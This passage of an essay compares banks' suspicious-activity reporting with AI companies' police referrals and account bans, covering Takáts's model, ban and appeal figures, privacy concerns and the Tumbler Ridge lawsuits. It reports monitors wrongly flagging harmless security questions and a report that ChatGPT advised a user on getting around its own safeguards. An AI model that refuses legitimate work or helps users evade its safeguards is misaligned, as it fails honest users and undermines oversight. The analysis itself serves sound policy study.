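| Moderate | Reports suspicious transfers | 18% | 74% |
| Above $410,000 | Reports everything | 100% | 16% |

The government investigates about 16% of all transfers in every row. In the middle row, the reports direct it to the right transfers. In the last row, it has to pick at random, as it would if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts called the rise and fall of prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue falls once tax rates are too high.

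The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government already investigates those crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught, and adding a large fine would push it to report everything. To make banks more selective, Takáts proposed smaller fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good record, and a fee that banks would pay for each report.

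US figures fit the prediction. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a few years of national totals are not enough to separate the effect of fines from that of other changes, such as the shift of attention to terrorism after 2001.

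Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, and suggests that the Italian banks had not reached that point.

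### What happens to banks' reports

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017 and published the totals in *Getting to Effectiveness*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million |
| Suspicious activity reports filed | Over 640,000 |
| Share of those reports that led to police inquiries, at the median bank | 4% |

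About 4% of alerts became reports, so if the median applied to all the banks, roughly one alert in 600 led to a police inquiry. The banks employed over 14,000 people to do this work and spent about $2.4 billion. Another of the institute's surveys, cited in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, found that each report took an average of 21.4 hours, compared with the government's estimate of about two. At that rate, banks spend about 535 hours writing reports for each one that police follow up.

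The institute represents companies that pay for this system and want lighter rules. Its measure of usefulness is also narrow, because police can search the reports in a government database without contacting the bank. The 4% figure comes only from banks that recorded police inquiries. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined proposals to double the dollar thresholds for reporting. It cited an estimate that doubling them would have reduced the number of suspicious activity reports banks filed in 2018 by 21%. Police agencies were concerned about losing those reports.

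GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the government doesn't regularly tell banks which reports helped, so banks can't settle the argument from their own records. Baer says in *Testimony of Greg Baer* that examiners assess large banks on things they can count, such as the number of alerts and reports. Baer was speaking for the banking industry, but his complaint applies just as well to AI companies. If the public judges them on the number of referrals, they can improve their record by referring more people, whether or not the police find anything.

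The crying-wolf problem does not yet seem serious for AI. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in a quarter, while 19 banks filed 640,000 reports in a year. An AI company can also send the police the conversation and its investigators' reasoning, which removes much of the coarseness that causes the problem in Takáts's model. But officers have to respond to a possible threat to life much faster than to an odd bank transfer, so fewer reports could overwhelm them. If courts made AI companies pay heavily for each missed attack and nothing for each needless referral, the companies would have the same incentives as the bank in the model.

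### Wrongful bans

Bans are far more common than police referrals. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversing 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The table also covers the three previous half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
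| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals include bans for reasons other than misuse, such as opening an account from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so it's unclear how many of the 11.4 million people or machines were trying to cause harm.

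Reversals are a poor measure of wrongful bans, because an innocent person may give up or open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. About 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed in 2026. If everyone banned were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, and reviewers judged every appeal correctly, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been wrong. That figure is almost certainly too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than the operators of bulk fake accounts. The true number probably lies between 42,000, the number of bans reversed, and 1.2 million.

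The trend is worrying too. Anthropic (2025) reported about 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and the total a year later was only 1.45 million, according to Anthropic. Bans then rose almost eightfold in six months, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Either the company made proportionately more mistakes, or it became more willing to admit them. Anthropic (2025) reported the fewest bans in the table for the first half of 2025, when the success rate on appeal was also the lowest.

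Among honest users, security researchers and writers are especially likely to be flagged or given limited answers. Kramár and colleagues' tests showed that a monitor can wrongly flag harmless security questions far more often than ordinary prompts. A flag does not necessarily lead to a ban, and no published figures show how many researchers or novelists have lost an account. OpenAI's new limits on answers about past mass attacks will affect some of these users even when nothing is flagged, because the limits apply whatever the "reason for asking". A journalist or novelist who wants to reconstruct an attack will get the same limited answer as someone who admires the attacker.

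*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes an English-teaching business in Portugal with almost a million social media followers. Meta banned it for fraud, rejected an appeal a week later and allowed no further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for a human to review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the accounts in question.

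Even if Meta is right about the average, an AI that judges appeals may repeat the mistakes of the AI that imposed the bans. A person who sees evidence the monitor never had, such as a client's permission for a security test, is a better check. Successful appeals also give the provider labeled examples of innocent cases its monitor got wrong, with little extra work. It could otherwise find these cases only by auditing its bans.

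### Privacy and the duty to warn

Critics of police referrals fear that chatbots will become a form of surveillance. Futurism quoted a blogger who recalled that large technology companies had cooperated with US government spying, and a public defender who worried about lawyers who use AI to sort evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for conversations with AI to have the privacy people expect with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

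Their case is stronger than a dislike of being watched. People use chatbots to write about anger and violent thoughts they would not act on, and the woman in Florida said she had been doing exactly that. If such users expect a visit from the police, some will stop writing, including a few who might have accepted help. Some may also turn to a model that nobody monitors. This harms many people, most of whom never appear in any count of referrals.

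The families have a powerful argument too. OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's conversations and judged them serious enough to close her account, so she had already lost some of her privacy when they decided not to call the police. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have acted on the conversations, because only the company knew about them. Dozens of lawsuits allege that OpenAI was negligent (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, backed the plaintiffs and accused the company of abandoning mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

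OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument concerns what ChatGPT wrote, and it seems weaker against the complaint that staff read a warning and kept it to themselves.

A duty based on process could address much of the families' complaint without encouraging needless reports. A company would be liable if it ignored its own criteria, left serious alerts unread or failed to look for banned users who came back, but not merely because someone it had reviewed carefully went on to kill. U.S. Bank's penalties were largely for failures of process, since the bank had deliberately capped its alerts. But a company could write lenient criteria and follow them, so a regulator would have to examine the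 criteria as well.

That requires access, which OpenAI has resisted. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations sealed. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, refusing requests, the mildest response, had also failed.

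*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public. Outsiders should then be able to compare what the shooter wrote with the test that OpenAI's reviewers applied.
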